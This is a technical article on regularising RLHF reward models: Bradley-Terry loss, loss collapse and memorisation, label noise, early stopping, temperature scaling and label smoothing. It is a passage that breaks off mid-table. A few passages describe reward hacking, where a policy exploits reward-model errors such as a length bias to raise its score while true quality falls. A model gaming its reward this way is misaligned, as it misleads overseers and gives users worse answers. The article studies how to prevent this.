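# Regularising reward models trained on pairwise preferences to prevent loss collapse

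## How a reward model learns from pairs, and what it means for its loss to collapse

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its responses. Developers use it for tasks where nobody can write a formula for a good answer but most people can tell a better answer from a worse one. They first train a reward model on pairs of responses that people have compared. The reward model is a network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a number, called the score. Developers then train the language model, now called the policy, to produce responses that score highly. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, counts three steps, because the language model must learn to follow instructions before these two.

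Regularisation means changing training to keep a network from fitting its data too closely. Reward models need it because their standard training loss approaches zero only if the model assigns every recorded judgement a probability near one, and many of those judgements are mistakes or close calls.

### Pairs, scores and margins

Each training example consists of a prompt, two responses and a label that records which response a person preferred. People find it easier to compare responses than to grade them. Zhao (2026) points out in *From Approximation to Emergence* that a rater may have no idea whether an answer deserves a 7.3 or an 8.1 and still choose confidently between two answers. Annotators often use a graded scale from "much better" to "slightly better", but developers commonly reduce the grade to a binary label before training, which removes the difference between a narrow preference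 and an overwhelming one. The label is also relative, because, as Lambert explains in *Preference Data*, the "chosen" response is only the better of the two, and both may be wrong.

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes OpenAI's InstructGPT project, which employed about 40 contractors and had 33,000 prompts for reward-model training. Labellers ranked four to nine responses to each prompt, which gives 6 to 36 pairs per prompt.

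The margin, d, is the score of the response labelled better minus the score of the response labelled worse. The Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, turns the margin into a probability:

P(the label goes this way) = σ(d) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d))

A margin of 0 gives a probability of 50%, and a margin of 2 gives 88%. The probabilities depend only on the difference between scores, so adding a constant to every score for a prompt doesn't change them, and a score of 3 means nothing by itself.

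Training minimises the Bradley-Terry loss, −log σ(d), averaged over the pairs. This is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the label the annotator actually recorded, and minimising it amounts to logistic regression on score differences. Its gradient with respect to the margin is

−(1 − σ(d))

Each training step pushes the margin up with a force equal to the probability the model still gives to the opposite label. The force shrinks as the margin grows, but it never reaches zero or changes direction.

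| Margin d | Probability given to the label, σ(d) | Loss, −log σ(d) | Size of the gradient, 1 − σ(d) |
|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | 0.0067 | 5.007 | 0.993 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.881 | 0.127 | 0.119 |
| 5 | 0.9933 | 0.0067 | 0.0067 |
| 10 | 0.999955 | 0.000045 | 0.000045 |

The loss on a single pair reaches zero only at an infinite margin. Raising the margin from 5 to 10 lowers the loss by less than 0.007, but a larger margin always lowers it further, so the loss sets no limit on how far the margin can grow. In the top row, the margin of −5 means that the model strongly disagrees with the label. If the label is wrong, the model is right, yet this is where the push to change its scores is strongest.

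### Training the policy under a KL penalty

In the second stage the policy generates responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts the policy to raise the scores. Developers usually subtract a cost for moving away from the policy's starting point. The quantity to maximise, averaged over the policy's own responses, is

r(x, y) − β log [π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)]

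where r is the score of response y to prompt x, π is the policy and π_ref is its starting version. The average of the logarithm is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another, so the second term is called the KL penalty. It keeps the policy near the kind of text on which the reward model was trained. The coefficient β sets its strength, and practice varies a good deal: the Anthropic researchers behind *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) set it to 0.001 and thought that the penalty might be wholly unnecessary.

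This maximisation has an exact solution, which Zhao derives:

π(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) · e^(r(x, y)/β)

The best policy under the penalty shifts the starting probabilities towards high-scoring responses. The odds between two responses change by a factor of e^(d/β), where d is the margin between their scores. With β = 1, a margin of 1.1 triples the odds in favour of the higher-scoring response, and a margin of 10 multiplies them by about 22,000. The reward model therefore has to get the size of the margins right as well as the order of the responses.

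Many experiments on preference losses use direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method with no separate reward model. DPO rearranges the solution above to express the reward as r(x, y) = β log [π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term cancels when one response's reward is subtracted from the other's, so the margin d is β times the difference between the two responses' log-ratios. Developers put this margin into the loss −log σ(d) and train the policy on the labelled pairs, so the policy serves as its own implicit reward model. Because no probability can exceed 1, the margin can grow without limit only if the probability of the rejected response goes to zero.

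### The entropy floor

Suppose that people prefer response A to response B 75% of the time. If the reward model scores A above B by d, its expected loss on a fresh label is

0.75 · (−log σ(d)) + 0.25 · (−log σ(−d))

The expected loss is smallest, at 0.562, when σ(d) = 0.75, which is a margin of about 1.1. No model can do better, whatever its size or training time. A model that scores the two responses equally has an expected loss of 0.693. The expected loss rises to 1.26 at a margin of 5 and 2.50 at a margin of 10, because the quarter of labels that favour B then produce a very large loss.

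The 0.562 is the entropy of the label, the uncertainty that remains even when the true 75% is known. Expected loss equals this entropy plus the KL divergence between the true and predicted probabilities, which is never negative, so the expected loss cannot fall below 0.562. *MiCRo* (2025) uses this identity to prove that the loss of a single Bradley-Terry model has a lower bound whatever reward function it learns. The bound has an extra term when people fall into groups with different preferences.

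The lowest loss an actual reward model can reach can be higher than the entropy of the labels. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) splits the excess into two parts. One is the information lost when the network's internal representation fails to distinguish two responses. The other is the inconsistency in people's pooled preferences that no single score can express. In the paper's example, people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, each by two to one. The entropy of each label is 0.637, but no three scores can put A above B, B above C and C above A. The best option is to score all three equally, which gives a loss of 0.693. The decomposition also applies to DPO.

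Training loss can still come out near zero because the floor applies to fresh labels, whereas a training set often holds only one label for each pair. The loss on that label is −log σ(d), which has no floor above zero. But across many pairs on which people would split 75 to 25, a model can get well below 0.562 only by memorising the labels that individual pairs happened to receive, including the quarter that went against the majority.

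The rate at which labellers agree gives a rough estimate of the floor in practice. InstructGPT's labellers agreed 72.6% of the time. If two labellers' choices are independent draws from the same probabilities, the average entropy of a label is between 0.38 (when all the disagreement comes from pairs that are coin flips) and 0.45 (when every pair has the same split, about 84 to 16). A training loss of 0.01 on data like these would be far below that range and a warning sign.

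Loss collapse is the fall of the training loss towards zero as the model keeps increasing its margins to fit every label. It is unrelated to mode collapse, in which a policy comes to give much the same response every time.

Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, recorded such a fall in reward models built on a language model with one billion parameters. The training loss dropped sharply after every epoch (a full pass through the data). The pattern persisted when they continued five runs to ten epochs, and they concluded that the model had memorised all of its examples. Memorisation evidently does not require a large model, or even training the whole network. They trained only a small set of added weights, equal to 2% of the model's parameters, which generally leads to less memorisation than full training.

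They also measured which pairs the models memorised, by training on 25 overlapping subsets of the data and comparing the probability given to a pair's label when the pair was in the training set with the probability when it was not. The models disproportionately memorised pairs on which users had expressed a large preference, rather than the hard cases. On those pairs, the model could safely widen the margin and so lower the average loss.

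### Overconfidence, overfitting, label noise and reward hacking

People who discuss loss collapse often run these four together, and a remedy for one may do nothing for another.

A reward model is overconfident when it predicts preferences with higher probability than the rate at which they hold on new pairs. Avoiding overconfidence is part of calibration, which *Calibrated Preference Learning* (Thies, Bengs and colleagues, 2026) defines for rankings in general. For pairs, calibration means that if a model gives a set of responses an 80% probability of being preferred, 80% of them are. The usual measure, expected calibration error, sorts predictions into bins, takes the gap between average prediction and observed frequency in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighted by bin size. When Thies, Bengs and colleagues applied it to reward models on the benchmark RewardBench 2, more accurate models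 tended to be better calibrated, but the correlation was imperfect.

A reward model trained with the Bradley-Terry loss need not be overconfident. Anthropic's researchers typically trained theirs for a single epoch and plotted accuracy against the margin d. The models trained only on helpfulness data followed σ(d) very closely, and those trained on a mixture of helpfulness and harmlessness data were slightly underconfident. Calibration got worse at high scores, which a policy's outputs receive if its training succeeds.

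A model overfits when it gets better on its training data while getting worse on new data. In *Iterative Data Smoothing*, Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2024) observe that a reward model's test loss can get worse after one epoch, and they use an example with three options to trace the problem to rarely compared responses. Lambert writes that the most common practice is to train for only one epoch to avoid overfitting. At first, these accounts seem to conflict with the results in *A Long Way to Go* (2023), where accuracy on held-out pairs did not fall significantly even after five epochs.

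These findings are compatible because accuracy depends only on the sign of the margin, while the loss also depends on its size. On the 75% pair above, raising the margin from 1.1 to 5 leaves the model right three times out of four but more than doubles its expected loss. The damage may therefore not show up in held-out accuracy, although accuracy sometimes falls too. Verhoeven and colleagues found that accuracy was highest after one epoch, and that after three it had fallen from 65% to 63% on one dataset and from 72% to 69% on another.

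Even one epoch of training can cause overfitting. InstructGPT's reward model overfitted in a single pass when its developers shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, because each response appeared in several pairs and so contributed to several updates. Processing all the pairs from one prompt together solved the problem.

Label noise is in the data before any model is trained. Some of it comes from individual annotators being inconsistent with themselves. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants judged pairs again after three days and chose the same response in 68.0% of 75 comparisons. Where they had originally called one response only slightly better, they did so in 17 of 29 comparisons (58.6%). The sample is small, but it suggests that annotators barely prefer either response in many of the pairs they label "slightly better". In *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), people who re-annotated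 a human-verified dataset without AI tools matched the original labels 76% to 81% of the time.

Labels can disagree without any of them being wrong, though. The flip rate, ε, is the probability that a recorded preference is the reverse of the true one. A 75-25 split in favour of A could come from a population that really is divided, in which case 75% is the correct prediction, or from people who all prefer A but record the wrong answer a quarter of the time. The labels look identical in the two cases. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) formalises this problem for evenly split labels, whose entropy cannot be used to tell whether the two responses are equally good or the judging was too noisy to reveal the difference.

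Reward hacking happens in the second stage, when the policy raises its score by exploiting the reward model's errors instead of producing better responses. If this goes far enough, the result is overoptimisation, in which the learned reward keeps rising while true quality falls. Memorised labels are one source of exploitable errors, but a reward model can have many others. Verhoeven and colleagues found that their reward models relied too heavily on simple features such as length when scoring unseen pairs, which a policy can exploit by writing longer responses. In a starker example from Anthropic's researchers, the two responses to a question about how US presidential elections work were an admission of not knowing and a fluent account with subtle inaccuracies. Their reward models strongly preferred the inaccurate account, even though they were well calibrated on ordinary data.

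## Why a near-zero loss turns label errors into confident mistakes

A wrong label does the most damage when no other label contradicts it. Zhu and colleagues show this with an example small enough to solve by hand.

### One wrong label, one infinite reward

Suppose three responses, options 1, 2 and 3, have true rewards of 1, 0 and 0. Labels follow the Bradley-Terry model, so option 1 beats either of the others 73% of the time. The dataset contains 1,000 comparisons of option 1 with option 2, but only one of option 1 with option 3. The reward model is a table of three scores with no limit on their size, and training runs until the loss can fall no further.

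Option 1 wins about 731 of its 1,000 comparisons with option 2. The loss on these comparisons is smallest at a margin of log(731/269), or 1.0, which is the true value. Random variation in the labels would typically shift this margin by only about 0.07.

The single comparison involving option 3 has a 27% chance of wrongly labelling it as better than option 1. If that happens, the only loss term containing option 3's score is −log σ(r₃ − r₁), which keeps falling as r₃ rises, so the fitted reward of option 3 goes to infinity. A policy that maximises the fitted reward will then always choose option 3 and get a true reward of 0 when it could have had 1.

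If the label is right, option 3's fitted reward goes to minus infinity instead. The model then correctly ranks option 1 first, but it gives option 3 no chance of winning, when option 3 would win 27% of new comparisons. The model's top choice is therefore right 73% of the time, but its confidence is wrong whether or not the label is right.

The margin stays finite in any real training run. Once the margin on an uncontradicted pair is large, each doubling of the number of training steps adds only about 0.7 to it, but nothing in the loss reverses this growth.

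Zhu and colleagues turn the example into two theorems. Each of the n comparisons is between options 1 and 3 with probability 1/n, and otherwise between options 1 and 2. The first theorem is that for any n above 500, with probability at least 0.09, the fitted rewards have an expected loss on new comparisons that exceeds the loss of the true rewards by an arbitrarily large amount. The second is that, with probability at least 0.09, a policy that picks the highest-scoring option with no KL penalty has a true reward 1 below the best possible, a shortfall equal to the full reward available.

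The 0.09 comes from multiplying the chance that options 1 and 3 are compared exactly once (at least 0.36) by the chance that option 3 then wins (at least 0.26). This is conservative because it leaves out the cases where they are compared several times and option 3 wins every time, which raise the figure to about 0.11. For the first theorem, the cases where option 1 wins every time also count, since an infinite margin in the right direction makes the expected loss infinite too. Including them raises the probability to about one half.

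Both theorems depend on the comparison becoming rarer as the dataset grows. If the comparison probabilities stay fixed while n increases, the fitted rewards converge to the true ones. Zhu and colleagues argue that the rare case resembles training with about as many things to learn as samples, and that the probability of failure approaches 1 as the number of options grows. For example, if ten options are each compared with option 1 once, there is a 96% chance that at least one of them beats it.

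### Why frequent disagreements limit themselves

When both outcomes appear among the labels for a pair, the loss has a minimum at a finite margin, equal to the logarithm of wins over losses. Two wins and one loss give a margin of log 2, or 0.69. Beyond that point, the two wins push the margin up with a force that is fading towards zero, while the one loss pushes it down with a force that is approaching its maximum. An infinite margin requires unanimous labels, and unanimous mistakes quickly become unlikely as comparisons accumulate:

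| Comparisons of options 1 and 3 | Chance that option 3 wins them all | Chance that the labels are unanimous either way |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27% | 100% |
| 2 | 7.2% | 61% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 41% |
| 5 | 0.14% | 21% |
| 10 | 0.0002% | 4.4% |

Indirect evidence can also put option 1 back on top. If option 3 wins its one comparison with option 1 but loses one to option 2, its fitted score is about halfway between theirs.

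### Large networks and the second epoch

Most pairs in preference datasets are labelled only once. For *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), OpenAI researchers usually collected one label per comparison so that they could cover as many comparisons as possible. Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025) note in *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model* that open datasets still generally contain each pair only once. They calculate that when a pair's true preference probability is between 0.3 and 0.7, estimating it to within 10 percentage points takes between 28 and 97 labels, depending on the certainty required. Collecting that many labels for every pair would be too expensive.

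Unlike a table of scores, a network computes every score from shared features, so labels on similar pairs can contradict a wrong one. Whether they outweigh it depends on the network's capacity. Wu, Bartlett and colleagues (2025), in *Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression*, analyse logistic regression with at least as many effective parameters as training examples. Such a model can almost surely fit every training label, including the random errors. Under gradient descent, the weight vector then converges in direction, but its length and every training margin grow without limit. The proof assumes a linear model with normally distributed features. A reward model's final layer is also linear, but the layers below it change during training, so the result is only a guide to what happens in a deep network.

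The training loss can collapse even without wrong labels. In *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) trained ten reward models on the same data in different random orders and averaged their margins on each pair. They trained a new reward model on only the 10% of pairs with the largest average margins, whose labels are most likely to be right. Its training loss quickly fell to zero while its validation loss rose. Wang and colleagues concluded that the model had learned surface patterns sufficient to tell the two responses apart.

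The usual precaution is to train the reward model on each pair only once, a practice that goes back at least to OpenAI's *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). Cohere's *Command A* (2025), a report on its language model of that name, described reward models as prone to "high memorisation, causing catastrophic collapse in performance on a second epoch". Cohere therefore trained in two stages on different data, using soft targets in both. The first stage was a single epoch on about 4 million lower-quality pairs, and the second used about 350,000 better pairs and a lower learning rate.

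Other developers have trained for two epochs without trouble. *RewardBench 2* (2025), which introduced a benchmark for reward models, also reports on new reward models trained with different settings. Of the 18 that scored best on the benchmark, eight were trained for two epochs, and several of the models that worked well in policy training were trained for more than one. This is good evidence against always stopping after one epoch, but weaker evidence that memorisation is harmless, because the benchmark mostly measures whether the model ranks responses correctly, and the policy results come from the best intermediate checkpoint of each run. If a policy improved and then got worse as it exploited the reward model's errors, its best checkpoint would not show the decline.

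### How many labels are wrong

The harm from fitting every label depends on how many are wrong. In 2020, labellers on OpenAI's summarisation project agreed with researchers about 73% of the time. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) found a similar rate when three experts independently judged each of 5,651 pairs of research reports. Any two experts agreed 71.4% of the time, and all three agreed on 57.8% of pairs, so a single expert's label would go against the majority on about 14% of pairs. Agreement was highest on law and regulation and lowest on the arts.

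Annotators sometimes disagree sharply. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) examined HelpSteer2, a public dataset in which three to five people annotated each pair. It found that on 24% of all pairs, annotators preferred opposite responses and at least one of them had more than a slight preference.

Individual annotators are also inconsistent. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) looked for cases where one person gave two similar prompts scores at least 15 points apart. The median annotator did this on more than half of similar prompt pairs in the PRISM dataset and about a third in PluriHarms. Some of these differences may be deliberate, since the prompts were not identical.

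Disagreement alone does not reveal which labels are wrong. Researchers usually estimate that by comparing them with the judgements of a trained model:

- Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *When Data is the Algorithm*, scored five public preference datasets with an independent reward model. In four of them, it gave the chosen response the higher score in only 70% to 80% of pairs. The exception was a dataset of programming answers, where mistakes such as syntax errors are easier to see.
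- On HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public dataset of about 160,000 helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons, the ten reward models of Wang and colleagues had a negative average margin on about 25% of the pairs they had trained on.
- *RLTHF* (2025) flipped the labels that its model disputed, which were 25% of HH-RLHF and 20% of TL;DR, the dataset from OpenAI's summarisation project. Policies trained with DPO on the flipped labels improved more than policies trained on the originals.

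The judging model also makes mistakes, so these percentages are not error rates. But if the flips in *RLTHF* corrected more labels than they made wrong, as its results suggest, more than half of the disputed labels were wrong. That would put the error rate above 12% in HH-RLHF and above 10% in TL;DR.

Wang and colleagues found further support for this when they sorted a validation set by average margin and had GPT-4 label it again. GPT-4 agreed with 95.6% of the original labels among the 500 pairs with the largest margins, 54.4% where margins were near zero, and 16.4% among the 500 with the most negative margins. In that last group, the reward models and GPT-4 usually both disagreed with the human label. They may share biases, such as favouring longer answers, so this is strong evidence of error but not proof.

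*PaTaRM* (2025) retrained a Bradley-Terry reward model after randomly flipping 10% to 20% of the training labels. The model fitted the corrupted labels, but its best performance declined steadily as the number of flips grew.

### Stopping before the errors are fitted

Wang and colleagues found negative margins on some training pairs. Their reward models had therefore not memorised all the training pairs, because a model with near-zero training loss would have almost no negative margins. Early in training, a network mainly learns what many pairs have in common, and early stopping ends training before the model fits the exceptions.

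Zhu and colleagues prove a simple version for their table of scores. If all options start with equal scores, then after one gradient step the difference between any two scores is proportional to the difference between the options' net wins (wins minus losses). If option 3 has won its only comparison in the three-option example, option 1 has about 461 net wins, option 2 has −462 and option 3 has 1. Option 1 therefore gets the highest score by a wide margin, because the wrong label counts as only one label out of 1,001. Training to convergence would have put option 3 first.

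The first step has an obvious flaw, because its scores depend on how often annotators saw an option as well as how good the option is. Options 2 and 3 are equally good, yet option 3 scores far higher because it has been compared only once. An option that wins 510 of 1,000 comparisons would also outscore one that wins all five of its comparisons, by 20 net wins to 5. Zhu and colleagues accept that the scores after one step may be far from the truth. But when a policy is trained to maximise the score, undervaluing a rarely tested response is safer than giving it an enormous reward based on one label.

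Wu and colleagues show that when logistic regression training stops at the right moment, the predicted probabilities approach the true ones as the dataset grows, whereas training to convergence makes the expected loss unbounded and leaves a calibration error that does not go away. They also show that, for a broad class of problems, the early-stopped model needs only polynomially many examples to classify nearly as well as possible, while any model that fits every training label needs exponentially many.

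They also explain why early stopping counts as regularisation even though it leaves the loss function unchanged. The weights along the path of gradient descent resemble those that training would find with an explicit penalty on their squared length. The two differ in length by a factor between 0.585 and 3.415, and in direction by at most 45 degrees. Stopping earlier corresponds to a stronger penalty. In their proofs, choosing the ideal stopping time requires knowing the true weights, so developers have to estimate that time from validation data.

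Song, Watson and colleagues (2026), in *First-Order In-Context Shapley*, saw similar dynamics when they trained a nine-billion-parameter language model with DPO on HH-RLHF. They tracked pairs that a second language model had judged to be mislabelled. At step 100, the correct labels still outweighed the wrong ones. Gradients from these pairs opposed the model's overall update 56.7% of the time, compared with 37.0% for clean pairs, and the model ranked the responses in the labelled order in only 41% of these pairs, compared with 71% of clean ones.

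*A Long Way to Go* trained its reward models until accuracy on held-out pairs stopped rising, usually for one or two epochs. A stopping rule based on held-out loss can end training sooner, because the loss starts to rise when margins become too large, even if the ranking of responses is still improving.

Even stopping training at a good point does not make the reward model safe to optimise against. Zhu and colleagues trained reward models of 125 million, 1 billion and 3 billion parameters on labels from a larger reward model, whose scores they treated as the true reward. They kept the checkpoint with the lowest evaluation loss and trained a policy on it. With the standard loss, the policy's true reward still began to fall within a few thousand steps.

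### When a near-zero loss does less harm

A near-zero training loss can be appropriate. If almost everyone would prefer one response, as with a correct and an incorrect answer to a sum, the true preference probability is close to 1 and the margin should be large. Even with noisy labels, a model can lose its calibration and still rank responses well, as in the three-option example when the single label is correct. Wu and colleagues also allow that, on some problems, logistic regression trained to convergence may classify as well as possible even though its expected loss is unbounded.

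A good ranking is enough for best-of-n sampling, in which a developer generates several responses and keeps the one with the highest score, so the sizes of the margins are irrelevant. *RewardBench 2* compared 113 reward models this way, with 16 responses per prompt, and found a correlation of 0.87 between their benchmark scores and the quality of the responses they selected.

The best policy under a KL penalty, however, depends on the size of each margin. Zhu and colleagues' results on TL;DR suggest that this matters in practice. Overfitting reduced the reward models' test accuracy only slightly there, much less than on HH-RLHF, but policies trained on them had clearly lower true reward than policies trained on reward models that used iterative data smoothing, the group's method for softening labels.

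### Rescaling the scores after training

If a reward model ranks well but is overconfident, the easiest repair is temperature scaling. Developers divide every margin d by one number, the temperature T, so that the predicted probability becomes σ(d/T). They choose the T that gives the lowest loss on held-out pairs, without changing the network. If a model is right about 80% of the time but assigns 99% probability to its choices, the fitted T is above 1, which pulls its predictions towards 50%.

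Fitting the temperature T requires held-out pairs. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026), which audits models that choose between fixed options, shows that only mistakes on the calibration examples keep the best temperature from falling to zero, where every prediction would be certain. A model that has memorised its training pairs gets none of them wrong, so fitting T on them would make it even more confident.

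The improvement in average confidence can be large. *Safety-Flag* (2026) tested language models as content moderators and found all the general-purpose ones substantially overconfident, with best temperatures between 2.7 and 9.0. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) calibrated two open reward models with a related method, histogram binning, which groups predictions by confidence and replaces each with the frequency observed in its group. Calibrating on half of each dataset made the models' predictions match the labels in the other half more closely.

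Temperature scaling cannot correct the order of two responses, because dividing a margin by a positive number never changes its sign. If a reward model has memorised a wrong label and scores the worse response 8 points higher, a temperature of T = 4 reduces the gap to 2, which still gives the worse response an 88% chance of being preferred. The same temperature reduces a correct margin of 2 on another pair to 0.5, lowering a justified confidence of 88% to 62%. A single temperature has to compromise between the two pairs. *Small Heads, Strong Decisions* (2026) describes the same problem across whole datasets, where a shared temperature cannot correct a model that is overconfident on one source and underconfident on another.

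A model that is well calibrated after rescaling can therefore still rank a particular pair wrongly. Among 1,000 pairs predicted with 80% confidence, a perfectly calibrated model ranks 200 the wrong way round.

In policy training, dividing every reward score by T has the same effect as multiplying the KL penalty coefficient β by T. Under the KL penalty, a margin of d between two responses multiplies the odds between them by e^(d/β), and rescaling changes this factor to e^(d/(Tβ)). Developers could therefore get the same policy by leaving the reward model alone and strengthening the KL penalty. Either way, the policy shifts less towards the higher-scoring response in every pair, whether or not the reward model ranked the pair correctly.

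## Label smoothing: the same softened target for every pair

Label smoothing stops margins from growing past a chosen size during training, whereas temperature scaling shrinks inflated margins after training. Developers train the reward model to give each recorded label a probability of 1 − ε rather than 1. They use the same ε, called the smoothing parameter, for every pair and set it to a small number such as 0.1.

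Szegedy and colleagues introduced label smoothing for image classification in *Rethinking the Inception Architecture for Computer Vision* (2016). They took a tenth of the probability from the correct label and spread it evenly over 1,000 object classes. A preference label has only two possible values, so smoothing moves probability from the preferred response to the rejected one.

### From a softened target to a finite margin

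The smoothed loss on a pair with margin d is

−(1 − ε) log σ(d) − ε log σ(−d)

The first term is the Bradley-Terry loss for the recorded label, and the second is the loss for the opposite label. With ε = 0.1, the first term has a weight of 0.9 and the second a weight of 0.1 for every pair.

The formula simplifies because σ(−d) = e^(−d) · σ(d). Taking logarithms gives log σ(−d) = log σ(d) − d, and substituting this into the second term gives

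−(1 − ε) log σ(d) − ε [log σ(d) − d] = −log σ(d) + εd

The smoothed loss is therefore the ordinary loss plus ε times the margin. Wang, Gan and colleagues (2025) derive the same expression in *GRAM* and call the second term a regulariser.

As the margin grows, the ordinary loss has less and less left to lose, while the charge keeps rising at a constant rate. The gradient with respect to the margin is

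−(1 − σ(d)) + ε = σ(d) − (1 − ε)

The derivative of the smoothed loss with respect to d is zero when σ(d) = 1 − ε, at a margin of d = log((1 − ε)/ε). Training pushes the two scores apart below that margin and back together above it, whereas the ordinary loss always pushes them apart.

| Smoothing parameter ε | Target probability | Best margin | Lowest possible loss on a pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | infinite | 0 |
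| 0.01 | 99% | 4.60 | 0.056 |
| 0.05 | 95% | 2.94 | 0.199 |
| 0.1 | 90% | 2.20 | 0.325 |
| 0.2 | 80% | 1.39 | 0.500 |

Label smoothing penalises large margins. At ε = 0.1, a margin of 5 has a loss of 0.507 and a margin of 10 has a loss of 1.000, whereas the ordinary loss is nearly zero at both margins.

The training loss can no longer fall to zero, but the model can still memorise its training set. If it does, it gives every pair a margin of 2.20 and the training loss settles at 0.325, which seems much less worrying than 0.001. A developer therefore has to compare the loss with what the model could achieve without memorising. On pairs where people split 75 to 25, a model that predicts the split can reach an average smoothed loss of 0.611 at best, so a training loss near 0.325 on such data suggests memorisation.

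Memorisation also makes the model's confidence uninformative. The model gives the recorded label a 90% probability whether the true preference is 55% or 99%. If only 75% of the labels match what most people prefer, the model is still overconfident, though less than it would be without smoothing.

### The bias on well-sampled pairs

Smoothing also distorts preferences that the data measure accurately. Suppose a pair has thousands of labels, and 75% of them favour response A. Each label for A counts as 0.9 of a vote for A, and each label for B counts as 0.1 of a vote for A. The share of votes for A is then

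0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70

The loss is smallest when the model predicts 70%, which gives a margin of 0.85 instead of 1.10. More labels don't help, because the model still converges to 70%.

In general, a true preference of p becomes ε + (1 − 2ε)p. The distance from 50% shrinks by a fifth when ε is 0.1:

| True preference | Prediction at ε = 0.1 | True margin | Fitted margin |
|---|---|---|---|
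| 50% | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 60% | 58% | 0.41 | 0.32 |
| 75% | 70% | 1.10 | 0.85 |
| 90% | 82% | 2.20 | 1.52 |
| 99% | 89.2% | 4.60 | 2.11 |

Smoothing never changes the order of the two responses, since a preference above 50% stays above 50%. But it shrinks the margins of clear pairs most, which makes a strong preference harder to distinguish from a near-certain one. Under a KL penalty with β = 1, a true 99% preference should multiply the odds in favour of the better response by 99, but the smoothed margin multiplies them by about 8.

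How much this matters depends on the data. On the 75% pair, predicting 70% raises the expected loss on a fresh label by only 0.006, whereas the margin of 5 that smoothing prevents would more than double it. On a 99% pair, such as a correct and an incorrect answer to a sum, smoothing more than doubles the expected loss, from 0.056 to 0.135. The right ε is therefore much smaller for a dataset of arithmetic answers than for a dataset of poems.

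### Wrong labels and long chains

Smoothing does not identify wrong labels, and the model still fits them. In Zhu and colleagues' three-option example, smoothing with ε = 0.1 stops the wrong label from sending option 3's fitted reward to infinity, but still leaves option 3 ahead of option 1 by 2.20. That is nearly three times the smoothed margin of 0.78 from the thousand comparisons between options 1 and 2, where the true margin is 1.0.

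Label smoothing fixes the first of the two failures that Zhu and colleagues prove. The expected loss on new comparisons of options 1 and 3, which previously had no limit, is now 1.71, and the best possible is 0.58. The second failure remains, as a policy that picks the highest-scoring option still picks option 3 and gets a true reward of 0.

A policy under a KL penalty does benefit if the penalty is strong. The wrong label multiplies the odds in favour of option 3 by 9 when β = 1, and by about 3.5 billion when β = 0.1.

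Smoothing also does little to reduce the influence of a label that contradicts the model's prediction. At a margin of −5, where the prediction strongly contradicts the label, the gradient towards the label falls only from 0.993 to 0.893. At a margin of 2, where the prediction already matches the label, it falls from 0.119 to 0.019. Smoothing therefore raises the ratio between the two gradients from about 8 to about 47. Because it removes the incentive to keep widening margins on easy pairs, a larger share of the remaining gradient comes from labels that contradict the model's predictions, including wrong ones. Conservative DPO applies the smoothed loss to DPO's margins, so it has the same limitation. Correcting wrong labels without bias requires a different formula.

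The best margin of 2.20 also applies to each pair separately. Suppose a dataset has only three labels, which say that A beats B, B beats C and C beats D. If the model gives each pair its best margin, it scores A 6.59 above D. That implies 99.9% confidence that A beats D, although no label compares them. Each further comparison in the chain adds another 2.20 to the margin between the first and last responses.

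Direct comparisons reduce the problem but don't remove it. If annotators rank all four responses, so that the dataset contains all six pairs, no set of scores can meet the 90% target for every pair. The loss is smallest when A scores about 3.9 above D, which gives A a 98% chance of winning instead of 90%.

Responses outside the training set don't appear in the loss. Smoothing affects their scores only through the features the network learned from the training pairs. No term in the smoothed loss would prevent the network from scoring an unusual response 20 points above everything else, and a policy could find that response.

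### Mixed results on ordinary reward models

Accuracy doesn't depend on the size of the margins, so smoothing can raise accuracy on new pairs only indirectly. For example, a network might learn better features when it isn't widening margins to fit every label. Tests on ordinary reward models, which score one response at a time, haven't consistently shown such a gain in accuracy.

*Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs* (Yang, Ding and colleagues, 2024) compares reward models trained with and without smoothing on 40,000 or 400,000 pairs from Unified-Feedback, a large collection of preference data. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (Duan, Rong and colleagues, 2026) makes the same comparison on a newer base model. Both papers report accuracy on held-out pairs from the same collection and on three outside tests.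 HHH Alignment covers helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, MT-Bench contains human judgements of chatbot answers, and RewardBench covers chat, safety and reasoning. The table gives accuracy in per cent, first without smoothing and then with it.

| Base model and training pairs | Held-out pairs | HHH Alignment | MT-Bench | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B, 40,000 | 68.8 → 68.5 | 70.3 → 68.8 | 69.1 → 71.9 | 64.5 → 61.1 |
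| Gemma 2B, 400,000 | 72.1 → 71.5 | 73.4 → 72.1 | 71.2 → 71.2 | 68.2 → 70.6 |
| Gemma 2 (second generation) 2B, 40,000 | 74.5 → 74.7 | 84.2 → 81.5 | 73.3 → 74.7 | 75.7 → 76.6 |
| Gemma 2 (second generation) 2B, 400,000 | 76.6 → 76.6 | 86.4 → 85.4 | 75.2 → 75.4 | 77.5 → 79.2 |

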